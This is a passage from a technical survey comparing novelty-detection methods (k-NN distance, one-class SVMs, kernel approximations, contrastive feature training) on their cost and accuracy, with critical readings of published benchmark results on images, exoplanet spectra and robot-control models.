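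Platt and colleagues' solver changes two weights at a time, so it needs only the kernel values that involve those two vectors and does not have to store the whole kernel matrix. They report that its running time grew at most quadratically with the amount of data when ν was small. A larger ν made it much slower. On handwritten digits, training took 36 seconds at ν = 5% and 1,284 seconds at ν = 50% on a late-1990s computer.

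Fitting is still slow on large datasets. In *Decomposing one-class support vector machine into an ensemble*, Hayashi, Cimr and colleagues (2026) timed scikit-learn's one-class SVM on 86,672 74-dimensional vectors from a protein dataset, and fitting took almost eight minutes. If fitting time grows quadratically with the number of vectors, the same software would need about 29 hours for as many vectors as ImageNet has images. Each kernel value would also take longer to compute, because ImageNet's ResNet-50 features are 28 times as long.

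### Support vectors and the time per input

An RBF one-class SVM scores an input by computing its similarity to every support vector. At least a fraction ν of the training vectors are support vectors, a result known as the ν-property. At ν = 0.5, a common software default, an SVM trained on ImageNet would keep at least 640,584 vectors, which take up 5.2 GB. Scoring each input would take at least half as much computation as comparing it with the whole training set.

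Hayashi and colleagues report file sizes that are consistent with this. Their protein training set took 48.9 MB, and the SVM fitted with default settings took 25 MB, or 51% as much. Scoring took about 2.6 milliseconds per input.

At ν = 0.05 the minimum falls to 64,059 vectors and about 0.5 GB. But lowering ν for speed also changes the boundary.

A linear kernel avoids the problem at any ν. The weighted sum of inner products equals a single inner product with the vector w = Σ_i α_i x_i, which the software can compute once and store. For 2,048 features, w takes 8 KB and scoring takes 2,048 multiplications.

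### Exact and approximate neighbour search

The reference set for the k-NN distance takes up 10.5 GB for ImageNet, at 2,048 four-byte numbers per image. Exact search measures the distance to every reference vector, which requires about 2.6 billion multiplications per input. Sun and colleagues searched this way with Faiss, a software library for nearest-neighbour search. They found that k hardly affected the speed when it was below about 1,000, presumably because computing the distances takes most of the time.

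Approximate search avoids computing most of the distances. One common design groups the reference vectors into cells, each with a centre. A search compares the input with the centres and then only with the vectors in the closest cells. With 1,000 cells of equal size, searching the ten closest requires about 13,800 distances instead of 1.28 million. Other designs link each vector to some of its neighbours and follow the links towards the input. An index can also compress the vectors. At 64 bytes each instead of 8,192, the vectors for all of ImageNet would fit into 82 MB, but the distances would no longer be exact.

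If the search misses a true neighbour, it counts a more distant vector instead. If the vectors are not compressed, this error can only make the measured r_k too large, so some normal inputs look more novel than they are. A threshold set with the same approximate search allows for this, but it may have to be higher, and then more of the novel inputs pass as normal. A large k makes misses more likely. With 1,000 cells, an average cell holds 1,281 ImageNet vectors, so an input's 1,000 nearest neighbours probably lie in several cells.

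Sun and colleagues write that approximate search takes milliseconds even with billions of images, citing work by the developers of Faiss. Their own experiments used exact search, so they do not show how an approximate index would affect the FPR95. A billion vectors of this length would take up 8.2 terabytes uncompressed.

### Keeping only a sample

A simpler option is to keep only a random sample of the reference set. Sun and colleagues kept 1% of the ImageNet vectors, scaled k down to match, and measured an FPR95 of 54.32% on the ordinarily trained network, compared with 54.68% for the full set. FPR95 changed by no more than 1.1 points on any novel dataset. The sample takes up 105 MB.

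A smaller reference set leaves less room for subsampling at a fixed ratio k/n. For CIFAR-10, k = 50 with 50,000 vectors, so a 2% sample already brings k down to 1, and a smaller sample could not keep the same ratio.

Sampling is also risky when only a few vectors represent a legitimate kind of input. In the machine-sound data, ten of the 1,000 training recordings come from the rarer operating condition, and a random 1% sample has about a 90% chance of missing all ten. On ImageNet with k = 1,000, a group of ten images has little influence even in the full set, so omitting them matters less.

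Sampling helps the one-class SVM even more, because the time and memory needed to fit it grow faster than the data. With 1% of ImageNet, the kernel matrix shrinks from 6.6 terabytes to about 0.66 GB, and a general solver runs a million times faster. Feeney and colleagues fitted their one-class SVM on a sample in their Minecraft tests.

### Random Fourier features

The RBF kernel's own mapping has infinitely many dimensions, but a short list of random numbers can approximate it. The method, called random Fourier features, relies on the fact that the kernel is an average of cosines:

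exp(−γ‖x − y‖²) = average of cos(ωᵀ(x − y)),

where each entry of the random vector ω comes from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2γ. Each cosine splits into terms that involve x and y separately:

cos(ωᵀ(x − y)) = cos(ωᵀx) cos(ωᵀy) + sin(ωᵀx) sin(ωᵀy).

The procedure draws D random vectors ω, computes the cosine and sine of ωᵀx for each, and divides the results by √D. The inner product of the resulting lists for two inputs approximates their kernel value. With D = 4,096, the standard error is at most 0.011. This is accurate enough for most kernel widths but not for a very narrow kernel, where the ranking depends on differences between tiny similarities.

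A linear one-class SVM on these lists behaves approximately like one with an RBF kernel. Stochastic gradient descent can fit w, adjusting it after each small batch of training vectors. This needs no kernel matrix, and the time for one pass through the data grows in proportion to n.

Nguyen and Vien (2018), in *Scalable and Interpretable One-class SVMs with Deep Learning and Random Fourier Features*, combined a one-class SVM that uses random Fourier features with an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. They trained both together, so the training time includes learning the autoencoder's features. On ForestCover, their largest dataset, training took about 20 seconds, compared with 600 seconds for an ordinary one-class SVM on the raw data. Testing took 0.7 seconds instead of 200. The AUROC was slightly higher, at 94.9% compared with 93.0%.

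The random features account for only part of this gain, because the autoencoder also reduced each input from 54 numbers to 16. An ordinary SVM on features from a separately trained autoencoder of the same design took about 250 seconds to train and 80 to test. On about a thousand images of handwritten digits, the ordinary SVM was faster, training in 0.02 seconds while the combined model took 10.

### The Nyström method

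The Nyström method approximates the kernel with real training vectors instead of random ones. It selects M of them as landmarks and describes each input by its similarities to these landmarks. If k_x is the list of similarities for input x, and K is the kernel matrix of the landmarks, the approximation is

k(x, y) ≈ k_xᵀ K⁻¹ k_y.

With 2,048 landmarks, this requires about 2.6 billion kernel values for the ImageNet training set, instead of 1.6 trillion.

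The approximation is exact if x or y is a landmark and poor if both are far from every landmark. With an RBF kernel and a single landmark a, it reduces to k(x, a)·k(y, a). Two identical inputs whose similarity to a is 0.1 get a kernel value of 0.01, although the true value is 1. A rare kind of normal input without a landmark nearby can therefore look novel. Random Fourier features avoid this problem because their accuracy does not depend on where the training data lies.

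Fang and colleagues measured the savings from both approximations in their kernel PCA detector, which had a lower FPR95 than the k-NN distance on the same ResNet-50 features. The figures cover only the detector, not the network:

| Detector on ImageNet features | Time per image | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| k-NN distance, all vectors | 15.59 ms | 20 GiB |
| Kernel PCA, 4,096 random Fourier features | 0.464 ms | 93 MiB |
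| Kernel PCA, Nyström with 2,048 landmarks | 0.212 ms | 83 MiB |

The 20 GiB is about twice the 10.5 GB calculated above, which suggests they stored each number in eight bytes instead of four. Even with four-byte numbers, the k-NN distance would need about a hundred times as much memory as kernel PCA. They did not time a 1% sample, although using one would have removed most of the difference.

### Linear SVMs on deep features

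If a network arranges its features well, a linear kernel may be enough, with no need for approximation. Nguyen and Vien cite a 2016 design of this kind by Erfani and others, who trained a one-class SVM on features from a deep belief network, an early type of deep network. A linear kernel greatly reduces computation and storage, but the model then has only a single direction, which describes data from ten or a thousand classes poorly.

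A linear kernel can be less accurate than an RBF kernel on tabular data. Hayashi and colleagues tested both on 27 datasets, treating the smaller class of each as normal. A linear SVM trained by gradient descent had an average AUROC of 68.4%. The same training with a Nyström approximation of the RBF kernel reached 73.0%, and the ordinary RBF SVM reached 76.2%.

### One-point machines

Hayashi and colleagues propose to avoid the optimisation altogether by splitting the SVM into machines that each learn from a single training vector. With only one vector, the weights must sum to 1, so its weight is 1 and there is nothing to solve. The score is simply the input's similarity to that vector, minus a constant. The full method has four steps:

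1. Compute the mean of the training vectors.
2. Measure the similarity of each training vector to the mean.
3. Keep the N least similar vectors, for example 200, and build a machine for each.
4. Add up the machines' similarities to a new input, or take the largest, and flag the input if the result is low.

The reasoning is that support vectors are the most unusual training vectors, so a simple ranking can find them. If the method kept all the training vectors, adding their similarities to an input would give a kernel density estimate, which is the one-class SVM at ν = 1. Taking the largest similarity instead would rank inputs exactly as nearest-neighbour distance does.

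On the protein data, with the larger class as normal, the savings were large but so was the loss of accuracy:

| Method | Fitting | Scoring 58,301 inputs | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SVM | 477 s | 151 s | 86.1% |
| Many SVMs, each on 100 vectors | 0.53 s | 111 s | 86.1% |
| 200 one-point machines, summed | 0.27 s | 1.5 s | 68.1% |
| 1,000 one-point machines, summed | 0.53 s | 6.8 s | 64.3% |
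| Linear SVM, gradient descent | 0.10 s | 0.07 s | 17.6% |

The 200 machines also reduced the model file from 25 MB to 220 KB. Hayashi and colleagues conclude that their method keeps a similar AUROC. This is true of the average over the 27 datasets with the larger class as normal (63.5%, against 61.4% for the ordinary SVM), but the AUROC rose a lot on some datasets and fell a lot on others. On one set of satellite images, it rose from 23.1% to 70.1%.

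The selection rule can fail because it keeps only vectors far from the mean. Suppose the training data is spread evenly along a line from −10 to 10, and the rule keeps only the two end points. With γ = 0.1, a novel input at 12 then scores as more normal than a typical input at 0, because it is more similar to the kept vectors. The real optimisation prevents this by requiring every training vector with zero weight to have a weighted similarity of at least ρ. The problem could be worse for a classifier's features, because a whole class may lie closer to the overall mean than the others and lose all its vectors. Hayashi and colleagues did not test such features.

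Splitting the data into groups of 100 looks like a better compromise if fitting is the slow step. It made fitting about 900 times faster on the protein data without lowering the AUROC. Scoring remained slow because the groups together keep as many support vectors as one large SVM would. The ν-property applies within each group, so at ν = 0.5 at least half the vectors in every group are support vectors.

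### Adding new normal data

The user can add normal images to the k-NN detector by appending their vectors to the reference set, and remove images by deleting their vectors. After adding images, the user should rescale k and reset the threshold, since r_k shrinks as the set grows if k is fixed.

A one-class SVM usually needs refitting when new training vectors are added. Every vector outside its boundary has a weight of exactly 1/(νn), so adding even one ordinary vector changes n and therefore all of these weights. If the user fixes 1/(νn) instead of ν, a new vector inside the boundary gets zero weight and the old solution remains optimal, but a new vector outside the boundary still changes the solution.

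SVMs trained by gradient descent can continue training on the new data. Random Fourier features need no change, while the Nyström method may need new landmarks if the new data lies far from the old. Hayashi and colleagues suggest that one-point machines would make it easy to remove a training example's influence by deleting its machine. With deep features, however, the network has also learned from that example. If the network is retrained, its feature vectors change, so either method has to start again.

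The table compares the memory and computation needed for ImageNet with 2,048 features. Memory is calculated at four bytes per number, and computation is the number of multiplications needed to compare one input with the stored vectors.

| Detector | Fitting time | Memory at test time | Multiplications per input | New normal data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-NN, all vectors | none | 10.5 GB | 2.6 billion | append |
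| k-NN, 1% sample | none | 105 MB | 26 million | append a sample |
| One-class SVM, RBF, ν = 0.5 | up to order n³ | at least 5.2 GB | at least 1.3 billion | refit |
| One-class SVM, 4,096 random vectors ω | order n per pass | 34 MB | 8.4 million | continue training |
| One-class SVM, 2,048 Nyström landmarks | order n per pass | 17 MB | 4.2 million | continue training |
| One-class SVM, linear, gradient descent | order n per pass | 8 KB | 2,048 | continue training |

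### When neighbour search is slow

Sun and colleagues present the k-NN distance as about as fast as its rivals, but Pasarkar and Dieng, who proposed the Vendi Novelty Score, object that the search adds significant overhead at test time. Sun and colleagues measured 7.04 ms per ImageNet image with a plain softmax score and 10.31 ms with an exact search of the full reference set, an increase of 46%. With the 1% sample, the total was 7.04 ms, the same as with the softmax score.

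Whether 3.3 ms matters depends on how fast the network is. Pasarkar and Dieng ran a ResNet-50 with a simple logit-based detector in 0.59 ms per image, using the best batch size. They did not time the k-NN distance, but adding 3.3 ms would make the total more than six times as long. This estimate is rough because the hardware and batch sizes probably differed.

A 1% sample would remove most of this overhead. If search time is proportional to the number of vectors, searching the sample would take about 0.03 ms, or 6% of the network's time. Pasarkar and Dieng's own method added 0.19 ms.

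Their complaint is therefore justified when an exact search covers all ImageNet vectors and the network is fast and processes images in large batches. Sun and colleagues are right when the reference set is small or the network is slow. The CIFAR-10 set is small enough without sampling, since its 50,000 vectors of 512 numbers require about 26 million multiplications per input, the same as the ImageNet sample.

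The Mahalanobis distance was slower than the k-NN distance in Sun and colleagues' test, at 35.83 ms per image, but it need not be slower. Pasarkar and Dieng give its computation as proportional to the number of classes times the square of the number of features, which is about 4.2 billion multiplications for ImageNet. Because all classes share one covariance matrix, the software can instead rescale the input once and then measure ordinary distances to 1,000 rescaled class means. This gives the same scores with about 6.2 million multiplications.

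## Tests on the same features, and the part played by training

The k-NN distance and the one-class SVM depend on an input only through its feature vector, so neither can detect novelty that the features do not preserve. In tests that vary both features and scores, changing the features often affects the AUROC more than switching between reasonable scores. But fair comparisons are scarce because many studies tune some methods and leave others at fixed settings, and recent ones often leave out the one-class SVM.

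### Differences that the network discards

Every detector of this kind computes its score from the feature vector alone:

s(x) = g(φ(x)).

If two inputs x and x′ have the same features, φ(x) = φ(x′), they get the same score whatever the values of k, ν and γ. Suppose a network's only feature is the brightness of an image's left half minus that of its right half. A dark image with brightnesses 3 (left) and 1 (right) and a bright image with 7 and 5 both have the feature value 2, so no detector that works on this feature can tell them apart.

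Usually the loss is only partial. Suppose that a share q of the novel inputs have feature vectors with exactly the same distribution as the normal ones. Any score ranks these inputs above a random normal input half the time. Even if it ranks all the other novel inputs perfectly, its AUROC is only

(1 − q) + q/2 = 1 − q/2.

If a fraction q of novel inputs is indistinguishable from normal ones, a threshold that accepts 95% of normal inputs also accepts 95% of that fraction, so the FPR95 is at least 0.95q. With q = 40%, the best possible AUROC is 80% and the lowest possible FPR95 is 38%.

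Training a classifier can cause this loss, because telling its classes apart requires only the differences between them. Li and colleagues trained their network on airplanes, cats and trucks, which did not require it to learn what separates cats from dogs. A different training method can make the network keep more information, or place normal inputs closer together relative to novel ones.

### Supervised contrastive training

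Ordinary classification training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the softmax gives to the correct class. The loss falls as the correct logit pulls ahead of the others, but it does not directly require images of the same class to have similar feature vectors. Supervised contrastive training does. It compares the images in a batch with each other, and the loss for image i is

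L_i = −(1/|P_i|) Σ_{p in P_i} log [ exp(z_i·z_p/τ) / Σ_{a≠i} exp(z_i·z_a/τ) ],

where z_i is the network's normalised output for the image, P_i is the set of other images of the same class in the batch, and the temperature τ controls how strongly small differences in similarity count. The loss is low when z_i is more similar to images of its own class than to images of other classes.

For example, suppose a batch contains image i, another image of the same class with a cosine similarity of 0.9 to i, and one image of a different class. With τ = 0.1, the loss for i is 0.31 if its similarity to the image of the different class is 0.8, and 0.02 if it is 0.5. Training therefore pushes the other class away even when the image is already closer to its own class.

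Sun and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in both ways. During contrastive training, an extra set of layers called a projection head turned the 512 features into 128 numbers, and the loss applied to those numbers. The detector used the 512 features from before the head. Contrastive training lowered the average FPR95 of the k-NN distance from 29.15% to 11.07%, but the gain varied between novel datasets:

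| Novel data | Ordinary training | Supervised contrastive training |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 28.0% | 2.4% |
| LSUN scenes | 18.5% | 1.8% |
| iSUN scenes | 24.7% | 20.1% |
| Textures | 26.7% | 8.1% |
| Places365 scenes | 47.8% | 23.0% |

Besides using a different loss, the contrastive network trained for 500 passes through the data instead of 100 and started from a higher learning rate. It was also slightly more accurate as a classifier, at 95.07% compared with 94.21%. Some of the improvement may therefore come from longer training.

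Near novelty remained difficult. With CIFAR-100 as the novel data, the k-NN distance on the contrastive features had an FPR95 of 38.8%. Contrastive training lowered the average FPR95 of the Mahalanobis distance but raised its FPR95 on iSUN from 6.0% to 33.6%.

### CenterLoss and tighter clusters

If compact classes explain the gain from contrastive training, making them even more compact might help further. CenterLoss does this by adding a penalty to the cross-entropy loss. The penalty grows with the squared distance between an image's feature vector and a centre for its class.

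*Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) compares networks trained with and without this penalty on CIFAR-10. Each was a ResNet-18 that combined 128 features from an early stage, which respond mainly to texture, with 512 from the last stage. The detector normalised the combined features and computed three numbers for each image: the logarithm of the Mahalanobis distance, the highest cosine similarity to a class mean, and the entropy of the classifier's probabilities, which is high when they are spread across many classes. A small network then turned these numbers into a novelty score. It was trained on normal images, together with 5,000 photographs of house numbers and 2,000 images of random noise.

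| | With CenterLoss | Without CenterLoss |
|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy | 93.40% | 93.11% |
| AUROC, house numbers | 91.63% | 93.72% |
| AUROC, 50 CIFAR-100 classes | 89.55% | 90.79% |
| AUROC, random noise | 99.80% | 100.00% |
| Average AUROC | 93.66% | 94.83% |

CenterLoss made the classes more compact. The ratio of the distance between classes to the spread within them rose from 2.5 to 7.5. But detection became slightly worse on all three kinds of novel data, and the paper concludes that better geometry for classification is not necessarily better for detection.

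The evidence for a loss of 1.17 points is thin, because it comes from one training run with CenterLoss and one without. Over five runs with different random starting values, the version with CenterLoss averaged an AUROC of 93.37%, with a standard deviation of 0.85 points and a range of 92.09% to 94.48%. The one run without CenterLoss was better than all five, which is suggestive, but a difference this size could easily arise by chance. In another comparison, the paper wrongly reports a small decline when the house numbers were left out of the detector's training, although the average AUROC rose from 93.66% to 93.77%.

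The paper suggests that tight clusters may cause the harm in two ways. They may reduce the room for novel inputs to stand apart, and they may make the covariance matrix unreliable by leaving almost no variance in some directions. The covariance problem would affect the Mahalanobis distance but not the k-NN distance, which uses no covariance matrix. The study did not compute the k-NN distance or a one-class SVM on both sets of features, so it does not show whether CenterLoss harms either method.

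Its comparison with the k-NN distance is also unequal. The k-NN distance averaged an AUROC of 89.67%, about five points below the full method, but it was used on a separately trained network with a classification accuracy of only 87.06%, and it had no examples of house numbers to learn from.

The CenterLoss result can be consistent with the gain from contrastive training, because detection depends on the spread of normal inputs relative to their distance from novel ones. Suppose normal inputs are typically 0.2 from their neighbours and novel inputs are 0.6 away. If training halves both distances, the ranking by k-NN distance does not change. Changing them to 0.05 and 0.3 makes detection easier, while changing both to 0.05 makes it impossible. A measure of how compact the normal classes are cannot distinguish the last two cases, because it does not involve novel inputs.

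### One-class SVMs on self-supervised features

The fullest test of one-class SVMs on learned features deals with a single normal class, where the network has no class labels to learn from. Sohn, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning and Evaluating Representations for Deep One-Class Classification*, split the problem into two stages. They first trained a ResNet-18 on normal images alone, using a task that needs no labels, and then fitted a detector to its normalised features. Training on a task of this kind is called self-supervised learning. They compared four versions:

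- **Denoising:** the network receives an image with added noise and reconstructs the clean one.
- **Rotation prediction:** the network receives an image turned by 0°, 90°, 180° or 270° and predicts the angle.
- **Contrastive learning:** the network makes two altered copies of the same image similar and different images dissimilar. The loss resembles the supervised version above, but an image's only match is its own second copy.
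- **Contrastive learning with distribution augmentation:** the network also treats rotated versions of an image as different images.

For comparison, they used an untrained ResNet-18 with random weights and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet's labels. They treated each class of CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), and each of CIFAR-100's 20 broader categories, in turn as the normal class. In the remaining tests, the task was to distinguish cats from dogs and, in CelebA's photographs of faces, people without glasses from people with them.

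The one-class SVM used scikit-learn's default ν and the kernel width

γ = 10 / (m · Var(f)),

where m is the number of features and Var(f) is the variance of all their entries. This is ten times scikit-learn's default, so γ is at least 10 for normalised features. At γ = 10, two vectors 20° apart have a similarity of 0.30, and two vectors 60° apart have almost none. In the 2022 comparison, by contrast, γ was 1/512, more than 5,000 times smaller.

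The table shows the AUROC averaged over all 43 normal classes. The density estimate is the RBF SVM at ν = 1, where all weights are equal.

| Features | Linear SVM | RBF SVM | Density estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 50.1% | 66.5% | 65.9% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet labels | 70.9% | 84.0% | 83.7% |
| Denoising | 62.9% | 80.4% | 80.4% |
| Rotation prediction | 80.1% | 87.1% | 88.2% |
| Contrastive | 82.2% | 86.9% | 86.8% |
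| Contrastive, distribution augmentation | 86.7% | 89.9% | 89.8% |

The features mattered far more than the choice between the RBF SVM and the density estimate. Changing the features moved the RBF SVM's average by up to 23 points, while the two detectors never differed by more than 1.1 points on the same features. This agreement is to be expected, because at the default ν of 0.5 a training vector's weight in the SVM can be at most twice its weight in the density estimate.

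On CIFAR-10 alone, the RBF SVM reached 92.5% with the best features. In Ruff and colleagues' 2018 tests, the RBF SVM on compressed pixels and Deep SVDD had both reached only 64.8%. With suitable features, the old detector could therefore do much better than those early comparisons suggested.

### Linear and Gaussian detectors on good features

Better features also made the kernel less important. The RBF SVM was 16.4 points ahead of the linear SVM on features from a network with random weights, but only 3.2 points ahead on the best features. The linear one-class SVM came this close even though, as Sohn and colleagues point out, it is usually considered a poor choice.

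On CelebA, the linear one-class SVM did better than the RBF one, with an AUROC of 91.7% against 83.5% on ordinary contrastive features and 88.4% against 84.5% with distribution augmentation. Sohn and colleagues conclude that the RBF kernel is still better than a linear one. This is true on average, but CelebA accounts for only one of the 43 normal classes, so it hardly affects the average.

A single Gaussian fitted to the best features also did well, reaching 92.0% on CIFAR-10, 95.5% on Fashion-MNIST and 90.6% on CelebA. Its average over all the classes comes to 89.8%, the same as the density estimate's. With one normal class, a Gaussian's density ranks inputs exactly as the Mahalanobis distance to the mean does. The normal features must therefore have formed a fairly simple cluster, so a flexible boundary could improve the results only a little.

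This does not necessarily hold for a classifier with many classes, whose features form several clusters. Sohn and colleagues also did not test the k-NN distance, and at γ = 10 the kernel is so wide that the density estimate may rank inputs in a different order from the k-NN distance.

### Why evenly spread features hide novelty

Contrastive learning has a drawback when all the training images belong to one class. Its loss pushes every pair of different images apart, even two normal ones, whereas Deep SVDD pulls them together. As the number of images compared at once grows, the best way to minimise the part of the contrastive loss that pushes images apart is to spread the vectors evenly over the whole sphere.

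If the feature vectors of 360 normal inputs are spread evenly around a circle, for example, they are 1° apart, and the vector of any new input, normal or novel, lies within half a degree of one of them. The new input's nearest-neighbour distance is almost zero, and the density of the normal inputs is the same all around the circle, so neither the k-NN distance nor an RBF one-class SVM can identify novel inputs.

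Sohn and colleagues measured how far the outputs of the projection head were from an even spread, using a standard distance between distributions. Networks whose outputs were less evenly spread had a higher AUROC. The correlation was 0.91 when the detector also used those outputs and 0.77 when it used the features from before the head. The networks differed in batch size and in whether they used distribution augmentation, so the correlation alone does not prove that an even spread lowers AUROC, but the theory predicts the same pattern. After ordinary contrastive learning with large batches, detectors that used the head's outputs did little better than chance.

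Three changes reduced the problem:

1. Sohn and colleagues compared fewer images at once. A batch of 32 worked best, since batches below 16 made it hard to learn useful features at all. Contrastive learning for ordinary classification tends to work best with very large batches.
2. They discarded the projection head and used the features from before it, which were less specialised in the training task.
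3. They added images rotated by 90°, 180° and 270° to the training data and treated each as a separate image.

The rotated images take up part of the sphere, leaving less for the upright ones. If the four orientations each filled a quarter, three quarters of the sphere would contain no normal vectors. Novel images could then land in that empty region, though they would not have to. Distribution augmentation raised the RBF SVM's AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 89.0% to 92.5%.

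Rotation prediction needs normal images to have a usual orientation. When Sohn and colleagues rotated the CIFAR-10 training images at random, the AUROC of rotation prediction fell to 60.7%, while that of contrastive learning with distribution augmentation stayed at 92.4%.

Supervised contrastive training on several classes largely avoids the conflict, because it pulls images of the same class together and pushes apart only images of different classes.

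### A poor score on good features

Some scores work poorly even on good features. Earlier detectors based on rotation prediction treated an image as novel if the rotation classifier predicted its angle with low confidence. Sohn and colleagues replaced this score with a density estimate on the same network's features. This raised the average AUROC from 83.1% to 86.6%, and the AUROC on the photographs of people with glasses from 51.4% to 77.4%.

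The same change helped on MVTec, a set of photographs of 15 kinds of product and material, some with defects. The network learned from small patches, and the most novel patch determined an image's score. The AUROC rose from 71.0% with the rotation classifier to 83.5% with the density estimate.

### Tuning, contamination and small training sets

All the detectors in the study used fixed settings, which makes the comparison between them fairly even. But Sohn and colleagues chose the networks' learning rate, projection head depth, temperature and batch size using 500 normal and 500 novel CIFAR-10 images, which they acknowledge may violate the one-class assumption. They kept the same settings on the other datasets, so the CIFAR-10 results are the most likely to be too optimistic.

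Sohn and colleagues also mixed novel images into the training data, at shares from 0.5% to 10%. Detection worsened as the share grew, and at high shares it worsened more for the RBF SVM and the density estimate than for the linear SVM and the Gaussian. They attribute this difference to the kernel methods' reliance on the local neighbourhood.

The result changed when the network was trained on the mixed data but the detector was fitted to only 50 or 100 images known to be normal. Detection with contrastive features then improved as the share of novel images grew, probably because the network had learned to distinguish them from normal ones. Detection with rotation-prediction features still got worse. If most of the available data is unchecked, it may therefore be better to train the contrastive network on all of it and fit the detector only to the checked images.

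On CIFAR-10, contrastive learning with distribution augmentation needed only 100 training images to match the ImageNet network. Rotation prediction needed 250, and ordinary contrastive learning needed 1,000. These figures cover only the images used to learn the features, and the detectors were still fitted to 5,000 images in each case.

### Image classifiers in 2026

For classifiers with many classes, Pasarkar and Dieng compared their Vendi Novelty Score with 11 other detectors on the same networks. The networks were a ResNet-18 for each CIFAR dataset and, for ImageNet, a ResNet-50 and the transformers ViT-B/16 and Swin-T. The table shows the average AUROC over six novel datasets for CIFAR and five for ImageNet. It uses the version of the relative Mahalanobis distance computed on L2-normalised features. The Swin-T figures for this distance, the k-NN distance and kernel PCA were derived from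 published averages.

| Normal data, network | k-NN | Kernel PCA | Relative Mahalanobis | Vendi | Softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 92.2% | 92.3% | 91.4% | 93.1% | 89.8% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 81.7% | 80.5% | 81.6% | 82.3% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 78.9% | 70.0% | 85.3% | 89.3% | 81.5% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 78.9% | 72.4% | 88.1% | 87.5% | 81.0% |
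| ImageNet, Swin-T | 79.6% | 64.8% | 87.2% | 88.8% | 82.5% |

The k-NN distance was competitive on both CIFAR datasets but did worse than softmax confidence on ImageNet, mainly because of near novelty. On SSB-Hard, the more difficult of the two near datasets, the k-NN distance had an AUROC of 57.5% averaged over the three networks, compared with 70.9% for softmax confidence. On textures it did better, at 93.7% compared with 83.6%. Which method appears better can therefore depend on a benchmark's mix of near and far novelty.

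One of the k-NN results is almost certainly a copying error. The figures for ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 are identical on all five novel datasets, for both AUROC and false positive rate, although the networks are very different. The published averages count these figures twice. In the separate Swin-T result, the k-NN distance also performed much worse than the relative Mahalanobis distance.

Pasarkar and Dieng did not tune every method equally. The relative Mahalanobis distance and softmax confidence have no settings to tune. For the k-NN distance and their own method, they chose the settings that best separated normal images from random noise, which they admit may not represent the inputs a detector receives in use. They left kernel PCA at its recommended defaults because rebuilding it for many kernel widths would have taken too much computation.

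This could explain why kernel PCA did worse than the k-NN distance on ImageNet, the reverse of what Fang and colleagues found. The two studies also used partly different novel datasets. The new result shows that the defaults are unreliable, but it is weaker evidence of what a well-chosen kernel can do.

Much of the Vendi score's lead comes from weighting the classes by the classifier's probabilities. When Pasarkar and Dieng removed this weighting and kept only the lowest class score, the AUROC on ResNet-50 fell from 89.3% to 85.0%, just below the relative Mahalanobis distance. On the two transformers it was 87.3%, again close to that method. Adding similar weights to the Mahalanobis distance raised its result on ResNet-50 from 85.3% to 88.1%. Much of the difference between the methods on that network therefore comes from extra information rather than a better measure of distance.

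The rankings of methods that use no distances also changed with the network. AdaSCALE, which rescales a network's activations before computing the logits, was the best detector on ResNet-50, with an AUROC of 92.1%, but reached only 82.5% on ViT-B/16. A result on one network is therefore weak evidence for any detector. The benchmark did not include a one-class SVM, so it does not show how one with a suitable kernel would compare on these features.

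### Exoplanet spectra

*Hunting for "Oddballs" with Machine Learning* (Roman, Panek and colleagues, 2026) includes a one-class SVM in a test of detecting planets with unusual atmospheres. The test used simulated spectra, which record how much starlight a planet blocks at 52 wavelengths. Spectra from atmospheres with almost no carbon dioxide counted as normal, and those from atmospheres rich in it counted as novel. An autoencoder trained on normal spectra compressed each spectrum to eight features.

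Roman and colleagues applied three detectors to the original spectra and to the eight features. The first was an RBF one-class SVM with γ = 0.2 and ν = 0.01, and the second was the local outlier factor with 20 neighbours. The third used k-means clustering to summarise the normal data by ten centres, then scored each input by its distance to the nearest centre. The researchers added noise at several levels, measured in parts per million (ppm) of the starlight. The table shows the AUROC at the two highest noise levels.

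| Detector | Spectra, 30 ppm | Features, 30 ppm | Spectra, 50 ppm | Features, 50 ppm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-class SVM | 91.3% | 96.4% | 82.4% | 87.8% |
| k-means | 94.8% | 98.2% | 88.4% | 95.4% |
| Local outlier factor | 84.2% | 97.9% | 66.0% | 91.6% |

Every detector did better on the compressed features at every noise level. At 50 ppm, these features raised the local outlier factor's AUROC by more than 25 points. The autoencoder's reconstruction error, another common novelty score, had an AUROC of 89.3% at 30 ppm and 79.1% at 50 ppm, lower than any of the three detectors using the compressed features. At 10 ppm, all three detectors scored above 99.5% on these features, so the choice between them made little difference.

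The one-class SVM came last on the features at 30 and 50 ppm, but the test was not quite fair to it. Roman and colleagues report no tuning and used the same settings throughout. The scale of the features changes the effect of a fixed γ, but not that of a fixed number of centres or neighbours. Each spectrum was scaled to have a variance of 1 across its 52 values, so two unrelated spectra have a squared distance of about 104 and a similarity of e^(−20.8), or nearly zero. The autoencoder learns the scale of its eight features, so the same γ can give a much wider or narrower kernel for them. Choosing γ separately for each set of features might have changed the order.

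The k-means result is not a result for the k-NN distance, although Roman and colleagues present k-means as a version of it that needs less computation. Ten centres describe only the rough shape of the data, and averaging many noisy spectra into each centre removes noise that individual reference vectors would keep.

### Robot control

*Act, Think or Abstain* (Izzo, Bardaro and Matteucci, 2026) compared the k-NN distance with Gaussian mixtures on the features of two models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. A Gaussian mixture describes the normal data as several Gaussian clouds, without using class labels. For the mixtures, the novelty score was the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest cloud.

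Before a robot started a task, the detector reduced the model's visual features to 64 numbers with PCA. A small trained network then used the novelty score to choose between carrying out the task, reasoning further and refusing. Izzo and colleagues evaluated the choices with macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three options.

| Score on the same visual features | SmolVLA model | π₀ model |
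|---|---|---|
| k-NN distance, k = 1 | 73.9% | 74.6% |
| Gaussian mixture | 84.3% | 85.9% |

The gap of 10 to 11 points is large and appears with both models, but the tuning favoured the mixture. Izzo and colleagues fixed k at 1 so that the score would react to subtle anomalies, and they did not report trying a larger k. They chose three clouds for the mixture by comparing macro F1 scores on validation data that included failed tasks.

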